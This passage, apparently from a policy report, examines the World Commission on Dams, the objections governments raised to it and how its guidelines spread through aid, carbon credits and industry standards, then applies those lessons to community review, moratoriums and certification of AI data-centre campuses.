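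Briscoe sees the same double standard elsewhere. In 2010 the United States declined to support a World Bank loan for a South African coal plant, while coal supplied about half of US electricity. After the Commission reported, he says, a German official proposed a world body that would have to approve every new dam, but conceded when asked that such a body would be unconstitutional in Germany.

Governments can take land for public works if they pay for it. The consent rule would have ended that power where the land belonged to indigenous or tribal peoples, so one community could have stopped a project that served millions. The World Bank agreed that such peoples have rights but thought the state had to make the final decision.

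Briscoe calls the remaining problem *moral hazard*, meaning that one person decides and another lives with the result. A campaigner in California or Berlin who helps to stop a dam in Nepal still has electricity. He adds that people who speak for the poor may not share their opinions. A British study of the Indian press found that English-language papers, which served about 2% of the population, were more likely to oppose dams like Sardar Sarovar, while papers in local languages expressed a strong wish for development.

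Engineers and governments also found the guidelines impractical. Varma, the president of the dam engineers' association ICOLD, feared that repeated negotiation, mediation and expert review would make lenders and developers give up on water projects. He also argued that 10 to 20 people had benefited for each one displaced, which implies about 800 million beneficiaries. Even if that is right, it does not settle what the displaced should get. Berger had made the same point to reporters about the Narmada in 1992.

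The best evidence for Briscoe's charge of bias comes from an opponent of dams, Patrick McCully of the International Rivers Network. He wrote in 2001 that activists had used the Commission to continue their movement by other means, and he thought it had been vital to keep real power from governments. If Brazil, China, India, Japan and Turkey had formed a bloc among the stakeholders, he wrote, they would almost certainly have prevented a "progressive report". McCully was writing about a success and may have exaggerated his side's part in it.

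### Replies

Asmal answered the charge of overreach within days, saying that the guidelines were guidelines "with a small 'g'" and that governments did not have to obey them like laws. His preface to the World Commission on Dams report had already called the Commission "strictly advisory". Briscoe replies that the chapter on guidelines uses the word "compliance" more than 60 times and that campaigners immediately demanded that lenders comply. McCully and another leader of the International Rivers Network wrote at the launch that the recommendations "would virtually preclude future dam projects".

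The guidelines were advisory, but countries that needed loans were less free to ignore them. India had already kept paying for a dam on the Narmada after the World Bank left, and by 2001 the Bank was involved in only about 1% of dam building. Nepal and Ethiopia had fewer ways to pay, so a guideline that bound their lender would have bound them too. By 2010 China was financing more than 200 dams in other countries, and poor governments had less reason to fear the Bank's rules.

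The argument from elections has a large gap. China and Vietnam had no competitive elections, though Briscoe says the states in question were elected in most cases and accountable in all. At the Commission's hearing in Cairo, the speakers on the Aswan High Dam gave only the official history. The dam had displaced 120,000 Nubians, an ethnic minority in Egypt and Sudan, and some families were still waiting for the Egyptian government to recognise their claims. In Hanoi, the only Vietnamese people who spoke independently of the ministries worked for an international organisation.

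Kasrils's argument is much stronger, because South Africans had just won the vote. But elections do little to protect a small group when the majority gains from moving it. The Commission therefore based its recommendations on three United Nations declarations, on human rights, the right to development and the environment, which governments themselves had adopted. This answers the complaint that campaigners invented the values, but not complaints about the procedure, because none of the declarations requires a minister to negotiate a dam in stages.

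Indian campaigners add that officials had taken part all along. Ghosh's *10 years after WCD* quotes Himanshu Thakkar of the South Asia Network on Dams, Rivers and People, who says the water ministry tried to influence the report and then rejected it without consulting the rest of the government. He says the ministry thought the report gave too much weight to equity and to tribal peoples. An Indian official sat on the Commission's forum and the ministry supplied data, which weakens the ministry's claim that the Commission shut it out. But taking part did not commit the government to the report's conclusions.

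Many governments said their own laws already met the Commission's standards. India had environmental rules for dams, for example, but its authorities had rarely met the conditions of approval. Dubash and colleagues argue that this difference between law and practice had caused much of the conflict.

### Patkar's comment

The Commission does not seem to have been simply an instrument of the anti-dam movement. Most international campaign groups were pleased with its report, but Patkar wrote a separate comment because she thought it did not go far enough. Her comment calls dams "a symptom of the larger failure" of an unjust and destructive model of development. She argued that better planning would not be enough while that model continued to impose technologies such as large dams on people who gained little from them. According to the commissioners' foreword, she had missed the final meeting.

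At the launch Patkar told Suri that the Commission had not recommended an immediate halt to dam building "because of its composition". She also asked who had received the considerable benefits that the report says dams have brought. Nelson Mandela, the main speaker, defended his own government's decision to build another dam in Lesotho and apologised to those who had hoped for a different speech.

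Others agreed with Patkar. Brazil's movement of dam-affected people said the Commission had failed to expose the private interests behind the industry. Philip Williams, the founder of the International Rivers Network, called the focus on decision-making "an unacceptable compromise" and wrote that the Commission had been more of a peace process than a truth commission.

Complaints from both sides are hard to reconcile with the claim that one side wrote the report, though they don't prove it was fair, since a report can be wrong in two directions. The commissioners seem to have made a real compromise, in which opponents of dams gave up their demand for a moratorium and engineers accepted a much harder approval process. But the governments that had to follow that process had no one on the commission who could speak for them as a group.

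### What the governments were defending

For several of the objections, a different procedure might have changed the government's answer. Ethiopia complained that the case studies were too old to show how practice had improved in the 1980s and 1990s, and only one of the eight dams, Pak Mun, was recent. India said the report had not acknowledged its data. Governments and companies had no chance to comment on a summary of the evidence. Taking a few more months and studying a few newer dams could have dealt with most of these problems.

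No procedure would have satisfied India on the main point, because the ministry that rejected the report also built dams, had 695 under way and wanted more. Dubash and colleagues note that most early official replies came from water ministries, which gain from construction. In Laos, the industry minister dismissed the report, but staff at the environment agency welcomed it. A finance ministry that had paid for cost overruns might also have responded differently.

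The dispute over who should make the final decision is about principle, and Norway is the best example. It had developed its rivers long before and had little to gain from rejecting the report, which it praised. Yet it thought the Commission had "gone too far in the direction of consensus-based decision-making systems". In Norway, parliament makes the final decision on dams on behalf of everyone. If a friendly government makes the same objection as a hostile one, the objection deserves an answer on its merits.

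The complaint about rich countries is partly about fairness and partly about self-interest. It is unfair to introduce a rule just after rich countries have finished building their own dams. But the people whom a new dam would displace are also poor, and lower standards would shift the burden of that unfairness onto them. It would be fairer for rich countries to help pay for meeting the standards, but the Commission had no power to make them do so.

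### How the objections would apply to AI

Governments could turn each of these objections on a review of AI projects, and a reviewer can prepare for most of them.

| Objection | What a review could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unelected campaigners overrule elected governments | Have a government convene it, with each group naming its own member | Governments disagree with one another |
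| Rich countries built first | Apply the same terms to old campuses when they expand | Countries with few campuses still have the most left to build |
| Consent is a veto | Keep several sites on the list, so that a refusal moves the campus instead of stopping it | Power lines have fewer possible routes |
| Outsiders decide | Choose most members from the region | The company's head office may be an outsider as well |
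| The process is impractical | Fix a time limit and let grid and water applications go ahead meanwhile | Any limit is too long for a company that expects none |
| The members are biased | Let each side pick campuses to study, and publish draft evidence for comment | A company may call any ratepayer biased |

The objection about rich countries would carry less weight against an AI review than it did against the dams report. India could say that its data centres use about 0.8% of its electricity, as Saklani and Kapoor report, compared with 4.7% in the United States in 2024. But a dam would have brought water or electricity to poor households, while the owner of an AI campus decides who uses it unless the state has reserved some of the capacity.

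The veto also matters less for a data centre than for a dam, because the developer can usually build elsewhere on the same grid. The country loses little, although the developer may lose time.

### Competition between states

The Commission had no answer to a government that feared losing a project altogether, because a dam can't move to the next state. According to Saklani and Kapoor, investors had promised India's data centres more than $126 billion by the end of 2025, and the total should pass $180 billion in 2026. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh are among the states with special policies or investment packages to attract data centres.

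The fear that developers will leave is reasonable, even though nobody knows how often they do. A year's delay would cost the owner of the hypothetical campus $5–6 billion in revenue, about six times the $900 million tax exemption. If the review added a full year, a neighbouring state with no review could make the better offer even without a tax exemption. Some of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost, but a company racing its rivals will treat much of it as gone.

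A commission for the whole grid could reduce delays by studying the existing campuses once and publishing standard terms for new ones. Each project would then need only a short check. Developers could still avoid these terms by building on another grid or in another country.

### Competition with China

The United States government argues that it is in a race for AI, mainly with China. The White House made this argument in its AI plan of July 2025, and an executive order that month told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The Justice Department used a similar argument against the NAACP's suit over the gas turbines in Southaven.

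Delay could matter a lot in such a race. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months. If a country delayed every new campus by six months, its largest site would be about 55% as big as it could have been, for as long as that growth continued. A government that believes AI will determine its military position has a serious reason to refuse such a delay.

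A review of a single campus is different. On the same figures, delaying the example campus by six months would reduce a year's American AI capacity by about 1%, using Epoch AI's forecast of 20 to 30 gigawatts. A review that runs while the owner waits for a grid connection might cause no delay. Most of the measures a review would recommend also have no effect on speed. A minimum electricity bill, an exit fee or a guarantee for neighbours' house values changes who pays for the campus but not when it opens.

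So the review should avoid moratoriums and set a deadline for each stage. An official who thinks any new condition helps China would still object, but would have to explain why households, rather than some of the richest companies in the world, should pay for a project of national importance. If the project is vital to defence, taxpayers could fund it openly through the defence budget.

### Security secrecy

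In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Savannah River also produces tritium for nuclear weapons. A government can reasonably restrict visitors there, but it might extend the same secrecy to ordinary commercial data centres by calling their computers strategic.

A review of costs needs little information that would be useful to an enemy. Reviewers need to know how much power and water a data centre campus uses, how loud it is at the fence, and who paid for the substation, but not how the buildings are laid out, who the customers are or which models run there. Satellite images already give foreign governments a fair idea of a campus's size, so hiding its electricity use from the neighbours protects very little.

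Where some figures are sensitive, the two nominated readers could hold security clearances and certify a range. One weakness is that the government grants clearances and could turn down every candidate the residents proposed. In that case, the reviewers could publish an upper estimate based on the size of the cooling equipment and power lines, as they would for a company that refused to cooperate. If officials at a military campus forbid even that, the review has no good way to report the figures.

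### Fast permits

The state cleared two data centres in Visakhapatnam nine days after the applications, without a public hearing. An official could say that a Commission-style forum would have taken most of a year. Saklani and Kapoor argue that postponed questions come back as lawsuits, protests and expensive corrections. This seems right, since two court challenges to the projects are already pending. But construction is continuing in the meantime, so the state might still think it has saved time.

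Reviewers could use developers' wish for speed as an incentive. Suppose a government promised a decision within two months to any developer who accepted the standard terms on bills, water, noise and disclosure, while those who refused faced eight months of talks. By accepting, the owner of the example campus would gain six months, worth $2.5–3 billion in revenue. The trust and bank guarantees in the model agreement would cost about $32 million a year, so nearly any owner would accept.

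The bargain fails if the government has already offered faster approval without asking for anything in return. The American executive order based faster treatment mainly on a project's size and purpose, and didn't require the developer to promise the neighbours anything. Andhra Pradesh likewise promised its help with clearances in advance. The time to propose the bargain is therefore while lawmakers are still writing a fast-track rule.

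### Overriding local rules

Kasrils could speak for elected government against unelected groups. Opponents of an AI campus often hold office themselves. They include councillors, tribal governments and the two farmers who won seats in Bhogapuram. The government that overrules them is elected too, so both sides can claim to be accountable to voters.

Governments have overruled other public bodies in several ways. In May 2025 Angela Rayner, then Britain's housing secretary, approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, north of London, that the local council had refused. Mississippi took away its regulators' power to review contracts between utilities and data centres. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. However, the same order said that the national law he wanted should leave most state rules on data centre infrastructure in place,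 which suggests that the White House saw a limit to overriding the states.

There is a good argument for letting national governments approve some campuses over local objections. If every town can refuse, each may hope that the campus goes elsewhere, and a country could end up with too few. A national government can also consider the needs of the whole grid. But people living near a campus still need protection when their council loses its veto, so the power to overrule a council could come with a duty to compensate. A minister who used that power would have to impose the standard terms, with the larger guarantees that the council would have asked for.

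A review is useful in such a dispute only if it includes the level of government that makes the final decision. A county commission's findings would have little influence in a state that had removed the county's powers. A body that the state and its counties convened together would be harder to ignore, though a later legislature could still abolish it.

### Opponents as enemies of the nation

Saklani and Kapoor write that critics of Indian data centres are now sometimes called "anti-national". Gujarat's spokesman said much the same of Patkar in 1998. The label works because it shifts the argument from water or land to loyalty, and it can frighten witnesses away. A farmer who might lose a well has little reason to testify if the police may visit afterwards.

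The Commission's experience suggests ways to protect witnesses. Before it agreed to meet in Hanoi, it required the Vietnamese government to let participants from the whole region travel freely. An AI review could ask the government for a written promise that officials will not punish witnesses, publish that promise, and move the hearing if the government refuses. It could also take evidence in private, or let a lawyer or union read out a statement without naming the person who wrote it.

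An AI review should also avoid the trouble Asmal had over the court case. Courts are still hearing cases about Visakhapatnam and the Southaven turbines, so officials could refuse to discuss either place for the reason Gujarat gave. The review should still include disputed sites, because they are the best documented. It should bar anyone who is a party to a lawsuit from judging that site, and let the reviewers collect facts about it without saying who has broken the law. The members from India should include at least one person known for supporting data centres, so that the selection does not appear biased against them.

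These precautions can protect a review that a government is willing to tolerate, but not one whose findings would embarrass officials who have promised a company land and permits. Gujarat's government asked Delhi to stop a hearing even though it was to be held in another state and would cover dams in general. A review with better members or a better timetable would not have helped the people of Visakhapatnam either, because the state had chosen the sites and partners before residents had any formal chance to object.

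## Getting recommendations used without government support

A review can still have some effect after governments reject it, because other bodies also decide whether a project gets money and customers. Most of the big dam-building countries refused the Commission's guidelines, but aid agencies, the European Union and the hydropower industry each adopted part of them. Some of these bodies put real pressure on developers and others put hardly any. Comparing them helps show who could make an AI company accept terms that its government won't impose.

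### Dialogues and aid rules

The United Nations Environment Programme followed up the report with the Dams and Development Project, which ran from 2001 to 2007. The project gave supporters and critics of dams a place to keep talking and published examples of good practice, but participants did not have to adopt the guidelines. Sweden, Nepal and South Africa also held national consultations modelled on the Commission, according to Christopher Schulz's article *Revisiting the debate on large dams* in Water Power Magazine.

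Participants in a South African dialogue spent about three years working out which of the recommendations fitted the country's own laws. The government could accept this because the final say stayed in South Africa, even though its water minister had refused to surrender power to campaign groups. This is probably the best way to adapt global recommendations to one country, but the participants in such a dialogue have nothing they can withhold from a developer who ignores them.

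The German government told its development agencies to follow the Commission's guidelines, so a dam had to meet them to receive German aid, whatever the host government thought of the report. But German aid pays for few of the world's dams, and a government that dislikes the terms can borrow elsewhere.

Five years after the report's launch, few institutions had adopted all its recommendations, though it had become a standard reference, according to AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank* (2005). The World Bank had meanwhile set up another commission, on oil, gas and mining, and controlled it much more tightly, but rejected its recommendations too. So a convener that controls a review more closely won't necessarily use the results.

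### Carbon credits

The EU had the strongest rule on paper. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions could earn credits and sell them to companies in richer countries. The EU's 2004 Linking Directive let companies use these credits in Europe's carbon market, but hydropower plants above 20 megawatts first had to respect the Commission's criteria. This gave developers in China and India a financial reason to comply, although both countries had rejected the Commission's guidelines. Haya and Parekh (2011) calculated in *Hydropower in the CDM* that the two countries had 78% of the mechanism's registered hydropower projects.

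*Sustainable hydropower and carbon finance*, a paper from the London research institute IIED, reports that the scheme helped to finance more than 2,000 hydropower projects, with Europe as the main supporter. It also found that the rules were failing to ensure respect for the guidelines. According to River Resource Hub, a campaigners' website, no large hydropower project in the pipeline had proven that it complied. "Respect" is a vague test, and developers typically paid for the reports concluding that they had passed.

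The credits were also worth too little to change a government's decision. A dam that replaces coal power avoids roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At €10 a tonne, the credits add about €9 per megawatt-hour, or less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. India planned to add over 46 gigawatts of hydropower between 2007 and 2017, and Carbon Market Watch (2009) argued that the strategic reasons for such plans, including energy security and peak power, outweighed the credits' small effect. A government that would build the dam anyway can give up the credits and ignore the guidelines.

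The EU then gave up most of its influence by accepting credits from projects registered after 2012 only if they were in the least developed countries. Verra, a private body that issues credits for voluntary buyers, stopped accepting nearly all new hydropower projects in 2019, after crediting 197 in ten years, according to CarbonPlan's *Verra should address its hydropower offsets problem*. By then many people thought the dams would have been built without the credits, in which case the credits were not evidence of lower emissions.

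### The industry writes its own standard

The International Hydropower Association, the industry's trade body, criticised the Commission's report. It then worked with governments, banks and charities such as WWF and Oxfam on a replacement, the Hydropower Sustainability Assessment Protocol, which it launched in 2011. Movements of displaced people had a member on the Commission, Patkar, but no seat in the group that wrote the protocol.

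The Protocol kept most of the Commission's subjects, including resettlement, livelihoods, river flows and indigenous peoples. Assessors score a project on about twenty topics, each from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning basic good practice and 5 meaning proven best practice. The Protocol has no pass mark, so the owner of a badly run dam could still advertise that the dam had been assessed.

The Protocol's rule on consent was much weaker than the Commission's. A project could reach level 3 if affected indigenous groups generally supported the plans that concerned them, or had no major continuing objection. But a community might raise no major objection because it is frightened or badly informed. The Hydropower Sustainability Standard, which the industry launched in 2021, moved back towards the Commission's rule by asking for consent where a project puts indigenous peoples' rights at risk. It also added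 minimum requirements and three grades of certificate.

The Commission wanted an independent panel with at least one member whom the affected people supported. The industry's Protocol requires accredited assessors, but the developer decides whether to have an assessment and pays for it, so developers with the worst projects can avoid one. By the early 2020s, developers had published only a few dozen assessments, in an industry with thousands of large plants. *Debating dams*, in Advanced Science News, reports critics' complaint that too few companies use the Protocol.

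Supporters reply that the Commission never produced rules that an engineer could apply, while the Standard has measurable ones. In *25 years on from the World Commission on Dams* (2025), the Hydropower Sustainability Alliance, which now runs the scheme, applied its criteria to three notorious dams. Tucurui in Brazil would fail because it generates little electricity for the size of its reservoir and emits too much greenhouse gas. Sardar Sarovar would fail because officials never properly counted the people it would affect, and Pak Mun would fail because families' livelihoods got worse. This is a useful check that the criteria can reject a bad dam, but all three assessments came decades late and no owner was paying for them.

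The Alliance's best example of success is Jirau, a 3,750-megawatt plant in the Brazilian Amazon. Assessors praised most of it in 2012 but asked for better monitoring of resettled families, and more than a decade later the plant won a gold certificate. Brazil's movement of dam-affected people lists Jirau among the projects that seriously threaten communities and wildlife in the Amazon. Both can be right, since a dam can earn a certificate for good management even if its neighbours never wanted it. The Alliance admits that the Standard doesn't fully address early decisions, such as whether and where to build, and has launched a separate tool, HydroSelect, to help with them.

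### Whether dam building changed

Dam construction slowed after the Commission reported, but later recovered. By 2020, according to Water Power Magazine, governments and companies were planning or building thousands of large dams in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Balkans. Work was well under way on Arun 3 in Nepal, a project the World Bank had abandoned in 1995. The slowdown is also poor evidence of the Commission's influence because construction had already peaked in the early 1970s.

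New hydropower capacity has since fallen again, from 35–40 gigawatts a year in 2013–15 to 10–20 in 2022–24, according to *Rivers Rights Resistance* (2025), a collection by the campaign groups GegenStrömung and International Rivers. Prices are a better explanation for this than guidelines. In 2023, electricity from new solar plants cost an average of 4.4 US cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.7 cents for hydropower. A decade earlier, solar had cost four times as much as hydropower.

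International safeguards written for dams cover only about 10–15% of new hydropower dams, according to Down To Earth's *Big dams stage a comeback as concerns over climate change grow*. Lenders have written more rules, including the European Investment Bank's *Guidelines on Hydroelectric Power Development* (2019). But *Dams for development* (Dye and Saklani, 2025) argues that the World Bank has added new social and environmental goals on top of older practices and left the question of participation unresolved.

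The World Bank, for example, recently granted $350 million to the Rogun dam in Tajikistan, and ten other institutions may lend a billion more. The dam has displaced nearly 8,000 people so far and could displace another 52,000. Its expected cost has risen from $3 billion in 2006 to more than $12 billion. Campaigners compared the full-height dam with seven alternatives on the same budget and found that lower dams combined with solar power did better on nearly every measure. They say the lenders never seriously considered any of these. The comparison comes from opponents of the dam, but one of the Commission's main recommendations was to assess the options, and the lenders could have published a better assessment.

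Researchers rarely ask whether bodies like the Commission make a lasting difference, as Schulz points out, so any judgement is uncertain. The report clearly gave critics of dams a respected text to quote. *Challenges and opportunities for the governance of hydropower* (2026), a review in *Nature Sustainability*, concludes that the benefits of large dams are still disputed. It adds that Chinese leadership, private investment and climate policy now shape the industry. The World Bank, which the Commission's founders had most hoped to influence, now matters less to it.

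### Where the recommendations had force

A developer will accept a condition if refusing costs more than complying. The loss of German aid or European carbon credits outweighed the cost of complying for some dams but not for others, depending on whether the government had another source of money. The funder also has to be willing to withhold the money, which the World Bank was not, and someone other than the developer has to check compliance.

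Votes, like money, can get recommendations adopted. Brazil passed a law on the rights of people affected by dams in 2023, after the national movement of dam-affected people had organised support at every stage. The government still has to write the detailed rules, but the law applies however a dam is paid for. Deborah Moore, one of the twelve commissioners, says in *Rivers Rights Resistance* that the Commission had not built enough political power to sway governments and lenders. She now thinks building movements and finding sources of political power matter as much as establishing the facts.

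Opponents of AI data centres have the reverse problem. They have already stopped many projects, often before anyone had agreed on the facts or on what a good project would look like.

### Moratoriums and cancelled projects

Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a ban on data centers or a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals, by early October 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). New York was the first state to impose a moratorium statewide. Legislators in at least 15 states had introduced similar bills by August, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' briefing *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). But *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other governors and legislators hesitant to follow New York.

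Voters have been less hesitant. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned data centres completely, while Conneaut, Defiance and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, a twentieth of what the example campus draws.

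Two weeks later, Loudoun County in Virginia paused approvals of new data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield (2026), *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). The county gets 45% of its local taxes from data centres, so it is unlikely to be acting on rumours about the industry.

Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped. The yearly figures below come from the news site Heatmap, as reported by Uptime Intelligence (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Relae, a climate consultancy, as reported by McLaren (2026) in *Data center cancellations double*.

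| Period | Projects stopped in the United States | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | Not given | Heatmap |
| 2024 | 6 | Not given | Heatmap |
| 2025 | 25 | Not given | Heatmap |
| January–March 2026 | 20 | $41 billion | Water Foundation |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Relae |

The rows are only roughly comparable because each organisation uses its own definitions, but two quarters of 2026 already exceed the whole of 2025. Relae counted seven projects in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Of those 16, local governments refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson 2026) gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion.

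Larger figures include delays. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 75 projects, worth over $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. A two-month delay counts the same as a cancellation in that total, so it is a poor guide to how much capacity the country will lose.

Local moratoriums have had little effect on the industry as a whole so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, SemiAnalysis concluded that only three projects in areas with moratoriums were likely to be late, with about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts in those areas. Most moratoriums didn't cover the site, came after the permit, or would end before the developer needed approval. The three projects are about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, and about a tenth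 of Epoch AI's lower forecast for AI data centres.

The estimate leaves out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator, and it can't count campuses that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. SemiAnalysis also sells research to the industry. But other evidence is consistent with the estimate. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported from a property firm's figures that construction was at a record in mid-2026 and that Atlanta had overtaken northern Virginia as the busiest market. Some of the demand that one place turns away probably goes to another. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, had also disputed a widely repeated claim about delays, which they traced to an article on shortages of Chinese electrical parts.

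A moratorium is therefore most useful for the time it gives a county to prepare, since a county that only waits will face the same applications when the pause ends. The law firm Perkins Coie calls moratoriums regulatory "time-outs" in *The Rack Report* (2026), and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida writing rules before any developer applies. If a review took four months to set up and published early findings six months later, Loudoun would have them in the tenth month of its year-long pause, with two months left to write them into its zoning code.

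Moratoriums also have legal limits. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pass one because of doubts about their authority. Developers have begun to sue local governments over bans, and private intelligence firms are reportedly selling dossiers on the industry's critics, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A small county may decide it can't afford to defend its ban in court.

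### Who can put conditions on an AI campus

No lender has the influence over data centres that the World Bank once had over dams in poor countries, but several other bodies control something a developer needs. The table lists them for the example campus, roughly from strongest to weakest. For comparison, the trust and bank guarantees in the model agreement would cost the owner about $32 million a year.

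| Who | What they can withhold | Cost to the owner of refusing their terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy regulator and utility | Grid connection | $420–500 million for each month of delay | Authority mostly covers electricity |
| State tax authority | Sales tax exemption | $900 million on the first computers | States compete for campuses |
| Local zoning board | The site | Months of delay and a new search | Developer moves, sues or asks the state to step in |
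| AI company that rents the computers | Its contract | Up to $5–6 billion a year | Spare capacity is scarce |
| Lenders and insurers | Cheaper loans, or cover | About $19 million a year | Rich owners need them less |
| Public buyers | One contract | Small | They buy little |

Utilities and their regulators have the most influence because they control the power connection, and a data center campus can't earn anything without power. They already use large-load tariffs to protect other customers' bills. An energy regulator may have no legal power to add conditions on noise or wells, but if the owner had agreed to such conditions in a contract, the utility could enforce them by connecting the campus in stages. An owner can partly avoid this by burning gas on site, as SpaceXAI did in Mississippi. The air permit then becomes the main point of control.

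**Tax authorities.** The tax exemption provides unusually strong leverage because even a developer who would have come anyway wants the money. Complying with the model agreement would cost $640 million over 20 years, less than the $900 million saved on the first set of computers alone. A legislature would only need to add the conditions to an existing law. Doing so is politically difficult because officials who offer an exemption usually want to make it attractive.

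**Zoning boards.** Local boards have stopped more projects than anyone else on this list, and they can reject a campus for reasons that no regulator considers, such as noise. They lose most of their power after the vote. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), some developers who worry about losing a zoning fight are considering selling a site as soon as they have secured its power supply. The buyer would get an even more valuable site and would not be bound by the seller's promises unless the board had attached them to the land.

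**Large customers.** A large tenant, such as Anthropic at the two Memphis campuses, could put limits on noise or air pollution in its lease. Insisting on them is risky at present, because only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. The owner could probably find another customer, while the AI company might wait months for computers. Tenants will have more bargaining power if the shortage ends.

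**Lenders and insurers.** Suppose the owner borrows half of the $15 billion for its computers, and the bank charges a quarter of a percentage point less to campuses that meet the standard. That would save the owner about $19 million a year, which doesn't cover the $32 million. A bank has far more influence if it refuses to lend until the permits and agreements are in place. Refusing also protects the bank, because a lawsuit or a shutdown could stop the repayments. Many large banks have signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for project loans, but in rich countries the code relies mainly on national law. Banks have no such influence over a technology company that pays in cash.

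Such a company still has shareholders. In a securities filing in October 2025, Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its risks. A review could help investors assess these risks by publishing the unpaid cost of grid equipment for each campus, or the number of promises its owner had broken.

Governments also buy computing, and can set the terms of the contract. Canada's federal government has announced that it intends to procure a data centre in Ontario for CA$1.5–1.85 billion, according to DCD's *Canada puts out Advanced Procurement Notice for data center in Ontario*. The upper figure is about US$1.3 billion, or 0.2% of the $700 billion that the Water Foundation expects technology companies to spend on American data centres in 2026. Contracts of this size are too small to move the market, but a government could use one to test the standard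 terms and find out what they cost.

### A certificate for host communities

These bodies would have more influence if they all asked for the same thing. With a shared standard, a bank, a tenant or a town with one planner could demand a certificate without writing its own rules. The best-known existing schemes measure other things. Uptime Institute's Tier ratings cover how well a data centre withstands equipment failures, LEED covers the environmental design of buildings, and the EU's new ratings cover resources rather than people.

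Campaigners may not want a certificate for host communities. The Water Foundation says its proposals are not a checklist for a "good data center", because people should first decide whether a site should have one. The history of Jirau supports this worry. A certificate should therefore record that the owner considered other sites and that residents signed an agreement, and no owner should get one without both, however quiet and efficient the buildings are.

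Investors value hydropower certificates, and the Hydropower Sustainability Alliance says that the investment firm Victory Hill chose certification for its own hydropower fund. But if the owner of the example campus hires and pays the assessor, residents have little reason to trust the result. The regulator could choose and pay the assessor instead, as it would pay the compliance panel, and residents could nominate someone to read the evidence and comment in public. The scheme should also publish every failed assessment. The Alliance suggests that governments reward certified dams with faster licences, and a fast-track rule for campuses could also require a certificate.

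The review's members would need to write the first version soon. After the Commission reported, the hydropower industry organised itself better, took ten years to produce a substitute and settled the questions of consent and scoring largely in its own favour. AI companies are richer and already make joint pledges, so they could do the same in a few months.
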